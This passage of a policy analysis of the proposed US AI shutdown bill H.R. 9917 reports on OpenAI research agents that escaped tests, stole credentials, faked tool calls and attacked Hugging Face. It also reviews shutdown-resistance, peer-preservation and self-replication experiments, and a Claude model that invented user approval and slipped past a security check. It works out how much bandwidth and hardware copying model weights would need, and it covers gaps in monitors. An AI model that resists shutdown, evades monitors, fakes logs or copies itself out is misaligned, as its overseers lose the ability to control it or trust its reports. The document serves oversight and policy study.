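The agents of 19 July ran on a different unreleased model, in a separate run, but they regained administrator access with a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable storage. Ending the earlier agents' runs was not enough to protect OpenAI from the later ones.

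None of the capabilities the bill lists would deal with what the agents left behind. DHS could require a clean-up in an emergency order, because such an order may require any proportionate action. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and some of the clean-up had to be done at Hugging Face and at a cloud company whose customer's account the agents had used. Those companies would need a quick and accurate report of what the agents had done.

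### Matching an action to a run

To stop an internal model in time, a company has to know which runs exist, trace a suspicious action to its run, and have someone on duty who is authorized to end that run. OpenAI had trouble with all three, and tracing actions to runs was probably the hardest technically.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents within a few days, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Until early July, many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package service. When a strange request arrived, the credential showed only that it came from one of those workloads. OpenAI removed the shared credential after the July outage, but agents on the new message board still chose their own names, and any agent could post under another's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the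 end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A company could give each run its own cryptographic identity from the start and require every internal service to check and log it.

To reconstruct these events, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of AI model credits to help with the analysis. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts. They did not receive a set covering nearly all the agents on the board until the third visit, in mid-August. That pace is acceptable for an inquiry, but responders who have to decide which runs to stop need the same information within minutes.

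The agents had also tampered with part of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. A company should record commands from outside the machine the agent controls, because an agent with full control of a machine can falsify anything that machine reports.

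On 27 June, staff already knew which evaluation to stop but lacked a clear rule about when to stop it, so better identification would not have been enough. That rule can be much stricter for internal tests than for hosted models. Wrongly ending an evaluation wastes some computing time and annoys a research team, whereas wrongly withdrawing a hosted model can interrupt the work of millions of people. OpenAI reports that the July incident did not affect the availability of its products. Its staff could have stopped every cyber evaluation in June without customers noticing.

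### OpenAI's new monitoring and response

OpenAI has changed how it detects problems and its rules for stopping models. Before the incident, its monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting) focused on coding agents used by staff rather than on research runs. It is now extending this monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security.

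OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps take the full time, a run stops an hour after the monitor's finding. On 19 July that would have been 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

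The rule would also have changed the outcome on 27 June if it applied to alerts from ordinary security tools. The alert was not a false positive, so the default would have been to pause the run. The rule would require staff to show that suspicious activity was harmless, whereas previously they could decide that it was acceptable.

Two other changes address problems from the ten-day shutdown. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of run, type of agent or task, a control its responders lacked on 19 July. It also promises to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. In August, both changes were still plans or work in progress.

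The company has also tightened the sandboxes by requiring risky code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the machine and another around the cluster. An agent that defeats one set should still face the other. This should reduce the number of emergencies, but a company also needs to be able to stop the agents that escape.

OpenAI cites a reconstruction as evidence that the monitoring works. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI improved its detection after studying the same behaviour it was testing for. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and staff who are woken every night by harmless alerts will start to look for reasons to dismiss them. The outside investigators did not evaluate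 OpenAI's fixes, which were beyond the scope they had agreed with the company.

A better reason to expect the monitoring to help, at least with current models, is that the agents reasoned openly. They wrote at length about cheating and faking their transcripts, and showed little sign of trying to hide this reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. A monitor that reads chains of thought would have had plenty to flag. It would be much less useful against a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

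In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software from its commercial coding product reduced models' tendency to attack out-of-bounds infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had good reason to remove the classifiers, because they would have blocked the test itself. It is less clear why OpenAI also had to leave out the reviewer, which could have let agents attack their assigned targets while stopping them from attacking anything else.

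Later disclosures suggest that the problem went beyond one test and one company. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and Google has disclosed that Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May.

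### Whether an escaped test is still a test

The sponsors presented the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not allow DHS to respond to such an attack. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) pointed out that the attack began in an internal evaluation and so might not qualify for a shutdown order. CyberScoop's opinion piece states flatly that the bill "excludes the exact scenarios" that prompted it.

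Timing probably explains the mismatch. The draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and three days before it told the public, so its drafters probably did not have this attack in mind. The sponsors still kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the bill repeats the exclusion inside its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Without the exclusion, the attack would easily fit that definition, because the agents had instructions to use one specified flaw in one target, but they pursued a different goal on another company's systems.

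A company could argue that everything the agents did took place during a test. OpenAI started the runs to measure its models, the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the test continued until OpenAI ended it. The draft has no rule that a run stops counting as a test when it goes wrong.

DHS could reply that whether something counts as testing depends on where it happens as well as when. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", but nobody at OpenAI controlled Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The purpose of the exclusion also supports this reading. Companies need to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without having to report every instance to the government, but that need does not justify excusing real damage to outsiders.

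DHS's argument is weakest on the phrase "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. The draft may require a controlled environment only for red-teaming, not for other kinds of testing. DHS still seems to have the better case on Hugging Face. The events of 19 July are harder to judge, because those agents left their sandbox but mostly attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company could call part of its testing environment.

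The agents' behaviour in May occurred during training runs. The exclusion for testing might not apply to these, because training is not obviously "testing". But Lieu has said that the bill applies only once a company has completed its model, so an agent that escapes during training could fall outside the bill even if the exclusion doesn't apply.

Lieu argued in an August CNBC interview that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Several of the known hacks happened in tests, and DHS could not issue an emergency order over those if courts read the exclusion broadly.

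The exclusion applies to incident reports and emergency orders, not to the general duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which a company would have even without an incident. Even if the events of June had counted as a covered incident, the reporting deadline would have left DHS little chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI's staff traced the alert on 27 June, so a report would have been due by 12 July, the day after agents got into Hugging Face. If the period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI voluntarily told the public.

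### Whether the bill covers unreleased models

The bill can be read as excluding models that a company never offered to customers, such as OpenAI's research model. The tests for a covered entity repeatedly refer to "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, OpenAI would have no duties for the research model, which had no customers and no revenue. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. It then notes that the breach involved an unreleased model, citing Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

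The wider reading rests on the definition of covered technology, which has only a $100 million test of development cost and does not require a release. OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, so it must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". Those words can include any of the company's models that cost enough to develop, released or not. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model could well pass the cost test.

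Under the narrow reading, DHS could have ordered OpenAI to stop GPT-5.6 Sol in July because the model was on sale, assuming the testing exclusion did not prevent it. An order limited to that model would have stopped about 5% of the agents involved, and the rest could have continued. Unless DHS confined the order to internal use, it would also have cut off OpenAI's paying customers.

The wider reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, since they cited an incident caused mostly by an unreleased model. It also makes more sense as safety policy, because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, when they may know less about how it behaves. But a court might hesitate to extend large daily fines to models that the bill never mentions, and a company could reasonably cite the repeated phrase "such technology" to support the narrower reading.

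CISA could resolve this without new legislation when it updates the definitions, because the technology's "deployment" is one of the factors it must consider. A rule could extend a qualifying company's duties to every model above the cost threshold, including unreleased models and checkpoints in training.

The testing exclusion is harder to fix. Roll Call reported that CISA would also determine which security incidents the bill covers, but the draft gives it no power to redefine a covered incident. CISA could publish its own interpretation of "structured testing", but a company could challenge it in court. It would be safer for Congress to state in the bill that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the controlled environment or affects anyone who has not agreed to the test.

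DHS would still depend on the company to learn that something had gone wrong. Outsiders can tell when a hosted model misbehaves or disappears, but they can't see an internal run until it reaches them, as Hugging Face discovered. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting, "greater visibility into internal deployments" and a power to investigate serious incidents. The bill would provide some of this, including subpoena power. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI agreed the scope and could redact non-public information. With a subpoena, DHS could also ask why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

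## Experiments on whether models allow themselves to be shut down

Most experiments on shutdown resistance test whether a model obeys a message to stop. This differs from what OpenAI's staff did in July, when they ended its agents' runs without needing the agents' cooperation.

"Shutdown" can mean sending the model or its agent software an instruction to stop, which may depend on the model's cooperation. It can also mean ending the process that runs the model or taking away its hardware, in which case the model's reply makes no difference. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model's refusal to stop is only text, and that an operator can still revoke the credentials of the program that would act on that text, or cut the program's connection. The exception is a model whose tools can reach the system that carries out the shutdown.

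### Palisade's experiment

The best-known experiment gave the model access to the shutdown control. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

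*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Most models were also more likely to resist when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. This is a problem because a company would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

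Thorstad considers all this weak evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because Palisade studied one harmless task and, once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. That is a fair objection to a claim about catastrophe, but a company planning for an emergency order needs to know whether it can rely on a message to stop its agents, and with these models it could not.

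### Whether the models were confused

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a simpler explanation: the user had asked the models to solve the problems, a shutdown would prevent that, and the models did not know which instruction had priority. The researchers rebuilt the experiment and varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times.

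| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown request arriving only afterwards | 100% |

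The 7% figure is less serious than it looks, partly because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The threat to wipe the model is the most direct test of a survival drive, and it made no difference. When the shutdown request came late, complying didn't interfere with the task, and the models complied. The version about priority is harder to interpret because its message also explained how to comply. That explanation was added because some earlier runs had failed when the model thought the right response to a shutdown was to do nothing. It isn't clear how much each change contributed.

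Many models also treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini had advance warning and still failed to comply, it considered whether the message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their version of the experiment and also found them less effective than their own wording. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or three agents if a thousand were running.

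Both teams think the models resisted mainly to finish the task. A commenter under the Google DeepMind post replied that this is the worry, because staying switched on helps with almost any task and developers cannot write an instruction for every situation in which a model might work that out. One of the researchers answered that the models had reasoned about one particular task, which is not evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves. The disagreement matters for predicting how future models will behave, but less during an emergency, because an agent that has misunderstood its priorities can do as much damage as one that is trying to preserve itself.

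### Tests on 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more ordinary situations. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers ran 63,000 trials, using seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording.

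The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the shutdown request's digital signature to see whether the operator sent it. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read. In the test with false requests, the models should keep working.

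| Model | Did not stop, signature available (Terminal-Bench) | Did not stop, no signature (Terminal-Bench) | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
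| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's results show why signatures matter. When requests to stop were unsigned, it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, though it very rarely stopped for false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, including for most of the false requests. A model that stops for anybody is also a security problem. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

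In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to shut down came after the model had verified the request's signature. Kimi K3 postponed one verified shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When another request warned that the token budget was nearly gone, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. In the runs without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model just kept working, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss them.

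About 117 agents in a fleet of a thousand would keep working after a signed request at Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench, and hardly any would at Fable's. Grok 4.6 did far better here than Grok 4 did in Palisade's experiment, but the tests are not comparable. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded only their responses, so no model could tamper with a shutdown control. The test would also have given a perfect score to a model that persuaded its operator never to send the request.

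The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that in another experiment, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models deceived people to keep other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. An AI system wrote that summary, which gives no figures for how often the models did this. Still, a company that plans to have one model monitor another and shut it down should test whether the monitoring model will do so.

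### What developers report about their own models

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also provide evidence on whether models evade oversight more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategy to evade oversight. But Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

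Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's figures for the newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an investigation of the model's internal workings linked a concrete choice the model made to a belief that it was being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this belief makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the belief's effect.

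Biyani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using real developers' sessions. Two other AI models, acting as judges, found these tests about as realistic as transcripts of real use. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never failed to stop in these tests. This is probably the best evidence that the leading commercial models usually comply with a signed request, although it covers only 50 sessions, all of them coding.

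In a September headline, The Next Web described GPT-6 Astra as a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Sabotage and concealment as grounds for an order

None of these experiments would count as a covered incident under H.R. 9917, because the bill excludes structured testing. The same behaviour in ordinary use would fall under two of the bill's triggers, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

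Sabotage leaves fairly clear evidence. DHS would need records showing that somebody with authority gave the shutdown instruction and that the model kept running, along with a log of whatever interfered. It would also have to rule out an ordinary fault, since a scheduler that restarts a stopped copy is working normally. The U.S. House of Representatives draft also covers "interference", which does not obviously require a motive, so DHS would not have to settle whether models have survival drives. The draft doesn't specify who must interfere, so an employee who blocked a shutdown could also trigger an order.

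It is less clear whether merely ignoring an instruction counts, since disobedience is not necessarily sabotage. In most of the failures that Biyani and colleagues recorded on the benchmarks, the model only ignored the instruction. A request to drop one coding task may also not be an instruction to "shut down a covered technology".

The sabotage trigger applies only after somebody has tried to shut the model down. If that attempt failed, an order to use the same control again would achieve little. DHS would have to name a different one, such as revoking the agents' credentials or, as a last resort, cutting the power.

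Concealment is much harder to establish. The draft requires that the technology itself conceal a "capability, intention, or action". A hidden action is the easiest to prove, because investigators can compare the monitor's record with a log on a machine the model could not alter. They still have to show that the model hid the action rather than that the monitor missed it. A hidden capability is harder to prove. A model that fails a test in March and passes it in May may have held back the first time, or its users may have found better instructions. For a hidden intention, DHS would depend on the model's written reasoning or on readings of its internal workings, and experts could easily disagree about both. The model's denial would be weak evidence, since Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it.

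Yet trivial cases may qualify, because the draft sets no minimum harm for concealment. Anthropic found that a faulty security check had blocked Fable 5.1's routine commands during internal use. The model rewrote one command so that the check would not recognise it, but another safeguard blocked it. If a security check is a "monitoring mechanism" and a failed attempt counts, Anthropic would have had to report this within 15 days, and DHS could have issued an order. Any order would have to be proportionate, so it could hardly have required more than repairing the check.

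The draft sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision that an incident "has occurred". A court reviewing the order would presumably expect at least a reasoned explanation and some evidence in the record. DHS can subpoena documents and testimony before issuing an order, but the company's duty to preserve telemetry starts only with the order. By then the company may have deleted the logs that would have justified the order, so DHS should use its first subpoena to ask the company to preserve them.

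### Keeping the switch out of the model's reach

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports a concern that models may one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. Models in Palisade's experiment have already bypassed switches that consisted of a message, or a script on a machine they could alter. To bypass a control on a separate system, even a more intelligent model would need a way into that system, through a permission somebody gave it, a stolen password or a software flaw.

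The engineering solution is therefore to put the switch where the model cannot access it. Perez also concludes from the experiments that shutdown must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Companies should test their own switches against this standard by stopping agents without warning while they work.

Outsiders know little about whether companies meet this condition. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's standard for responsible AI, and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. A company may have better controls than its published framework describes. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on sandboxing and on classifiers that block actions during internal use. But separation failed at OpenAI in July, when agents obtained secrets belonging to the company's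 security monitoring tool.

An example from Anthropic suggests that the separation is hard to maintain when agents do engineering work. Fable 5.1 tried to delete a computing job to free hardware for an experiment. A check required the user's explicit approval, so the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user. The agent could evidently request changes to what ran on the company's machines, and the check accepted evidence that the agent could write itself. This does not show that Fable could have blocked its own shutdown. But requiring approval through a separate, signed channel would have prevented the false approval from working, and a shutdown control needs the same protection.

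H.R. 9917 would require a "technical capability" to shut a model down but would not require it to be independent of the model. A company could therefore meet this requirement with a control that its own agents have permission to change. CISA could address this in its voluntary standards, but a binding requirement would be better because a company that has given its agents wide access may be reluctant to take it away.

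## Copies of a model that have left the developer's control

Keeping the switch out of a model's reach helps only while the model runs on machines that the developer, a partner or a customer controls. If somebody, or the model itself, copies the weights to a machine elsewhere, that copy will keep running even if the developer stops all of its own inference.

Writers on AI often use "escape" for something less serious than a copy of a model leaving its developer's control. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the word for the July attack on Hugging Face, and *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) describes OpenAI's models as having "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". In that attack the weights apparently never left OpenAI's machines, so ending the runs was enough to stop the agents.

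Investigators facing an attack by an unknown AI agent may not know whether its model is running under the developer's control or is an escaped copy. If they suspect a particular model, its developer can pause all inference on that model for a few minutes. If the attack stops during the pause, the model was probably running under the developer's control. If the attack continues, it may come from an escaped copy or from a script that the agent left running, so investigators would have to check whether the attacker still adapts to the defenders' actions. The shutdown capability in H.R. 9917 would be useful for this test even if it could not stop an escaped copy.

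### What an escaped copy needs

The first step is to move the weights. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves that in about 13 minutes. The transfer takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit a second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, a common home speed.

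A developer can slow the copying of weights by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that store them. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025. They are awkward to maintain because engineers have good reasons to move weights quickly, for example to a cloud partner, and any exception made for them could also be used to take a copy out.

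The terabyte of weights then has to fit in the memory of accelerators. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H200, hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the sessions' working memory. Rounding every weight to half a byte would reduce quality somewhat, but four chips would then be enough. Either way, the copy needs one powerful server, not a data centre. A home computer is too small, since a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes and it would take 32 of them to hold the full terabyte.

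A criminal group could afford to rent such a server. Two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research. At that rate, eight would cost roughly $500 to $800 a day, and chips with more memory cost somewhat more.

All these needs give responders something to cut off:

| What the copy needs | Who can cut it off | What can go wrong |
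|---|---|---|
| A server with enough accelerators | The cloud company or the machine's owner | Nobody knows which server it is, or the owner is abroad and refuses |
| Payment | The cloud company, a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange | A copy on a hacked server pays nothing |
| Network access | The host or its internet provider | The copy keeps running and can resume if the connection returns |
| Credentials for other systems | Whoever issued them | Responders miss some, or the copy has created new accounts |
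| Stored weights for a restart | Whoever runs the storage | Another copy is in storage elsewhere |

Once responders have found the server, shutting down the copy is fairly easy. The host can first cut the network connection, which stops the copy from affecting anything outside the machine and preserves its memory as evidence. The host can then end the process and lock the stored files. If there are several copies, responders should disconnect them all at about the same time, because a copy that loses contact with another might move to a different server.

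Revoking credentials works best for agents that a company already manages. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which Axios reports can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product probably can't revoke a password that an escaped copy has stolen from someone outside the company.

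H.R. 9917 would give DHS little power over the people in the middle column of the table. An emergency order under the bill goes to "the covered entity at issue". A cloud company that unknowingly rented a server to an escaped copy would not earn $500 million from that model, so it would not normally be a covered entity. DHS could only ask it to cooperate, though it probably would, since stolen weights and hacking break any cloud company's terms of service. If the host were abroad, its own government might need to persuade it.

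### Whether models can copy themselves

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out, starting the model on new hardware, and staying there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. It had more trouble with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute scored each part separately, so a model never had to complete all four in a row.

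The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had by then tested more than 30 systems and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the steps together. They told an agent to break into a server they had deliberately made vulnerable, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Many runs ended early because the model refused, so the table gives the success rate with and without refusals.

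| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
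| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

As the second column shows, Claude and GPT copied Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because their own weights are on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. Qwen3.5-122B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its files were already on the machine where the agent worked. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights, and they are far smaller than a frontier model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly an eighth of the terabyte in the calculation above.

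In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. When the researchers tested Qwen3.5-122B on three servers in turn, it succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Multiplying these rates gives about one complete chain in a thousand if each copy gets a single try. A real copy could keep trying, but each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice it.

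The tests left out most of what would make an escape hard in practice. Each server had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and a password stored where a successful attacker would find it. The agents also knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have enough accelerators, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. But they didn't tune the agent software for the task, and many failures came from timeouts or from the agent reaching the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so a success rate above 81% is probably possible.

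Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over and uses them to work out how to infect others. Its creators therefore don't have to pay for its computing, and it would still have hardware if they lost all their accounts.

These results weaken Bill Gates's objection that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, at least for badly defended machines. They don't show whether copies could resist shutdown, because Air and colleagues ended the experiment themselves and no copy faced people trying to remove it.

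The evidence on whether a model would try to copy out its own weights depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment on models that protect other AI systems tested seven models and listed copying out weights among the things the models did to save a peer. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models never do this, but because the situations were designed to provoke the behaviour, they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary work.

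### No known escape of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a frontier model copying its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. But an escape could have gone unreported, because the developer might not notice it and outsiders could not easily recognise it. In July, for example, OpenAI at first did not notice that its agents had internet access.

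The best available example of a developer trying to recall a model's weights is Meta's response to the LLaMA leak. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, then one of the stronger language models, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then people all over the world were running the model, and the attempt failed within days. LLaMA was not dangerous, and Meta later chose to publish the weights of its successors.

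For a closed frontier model, the hardest step is probably the first, taking the weights from the developer. None of the published replication tests covers this step. A model would have to get into the storage, read a terabyte of weights and send them out without being stopped. The July agents' success inside OpenAI's research network suggests that this is not far-fetched.

Developers rely partly on AI monitors to catch such attempts, but published tests have found significant weaknesses in them. For its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so an ordinary misbehaving agent would probably be easier to catch. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's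 system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company had patched.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a capability that triggered stricter safeguards, but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. The companies may have decided that replication matters less than the hacking skills it requires, but the timing is odd because success rates were rising quickly in the same period.

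### What botnet takedowns suggest

Police and technology companies have long experience removing unwanted software from machines they don't own. A botnet is a network of hacked computers that a criminal group controls through command servers. A takedown usually targets those servers.

In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against Trickbot, a botnet that had infected more than a million computers since 2016. Microsoft and its partners identified 69 core servers and disabled 62. Trickbot's operators then tried to add 59 replacements, and the partners disabled all but one. Within about a week, Microsoft had taken down 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

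Trickbot survived the takedown. The security company Check Point later counted about 140,000 machines that Trickbot had infected after it. Police in eight countries took down a second botnet, Emotet, in January 2021, but that November Trickbot's operators were helping to rebuild it by installing it on computers they controlled. Trickbot's operators shut Trickbot down themselves in early 2022.

An escaped model would be harder to remove than the Trickbot network in one respect, because each copy would have the full weights and could act without instructions. Trickbot's infected computers needed instructions from command servers, so they did little while those servers were offline. Shutting down a model's central server, if it had one, would not stop the copies, so responders would have to find every one. If they found 94 of 100 copies, each of the remaining six could start spreading again.

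The hardware requirement helps responders. Trickbot could run on almost any office computer, whereas a trillion-weight model needs a server that rents for hundreds of dollars a day. Such servers are much rarer and mostly belong to companies with professional staff, and their owners have reason to investigate unexplained use. This advantage shrinks as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one older data-centre chip, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on a high-end consumer card.

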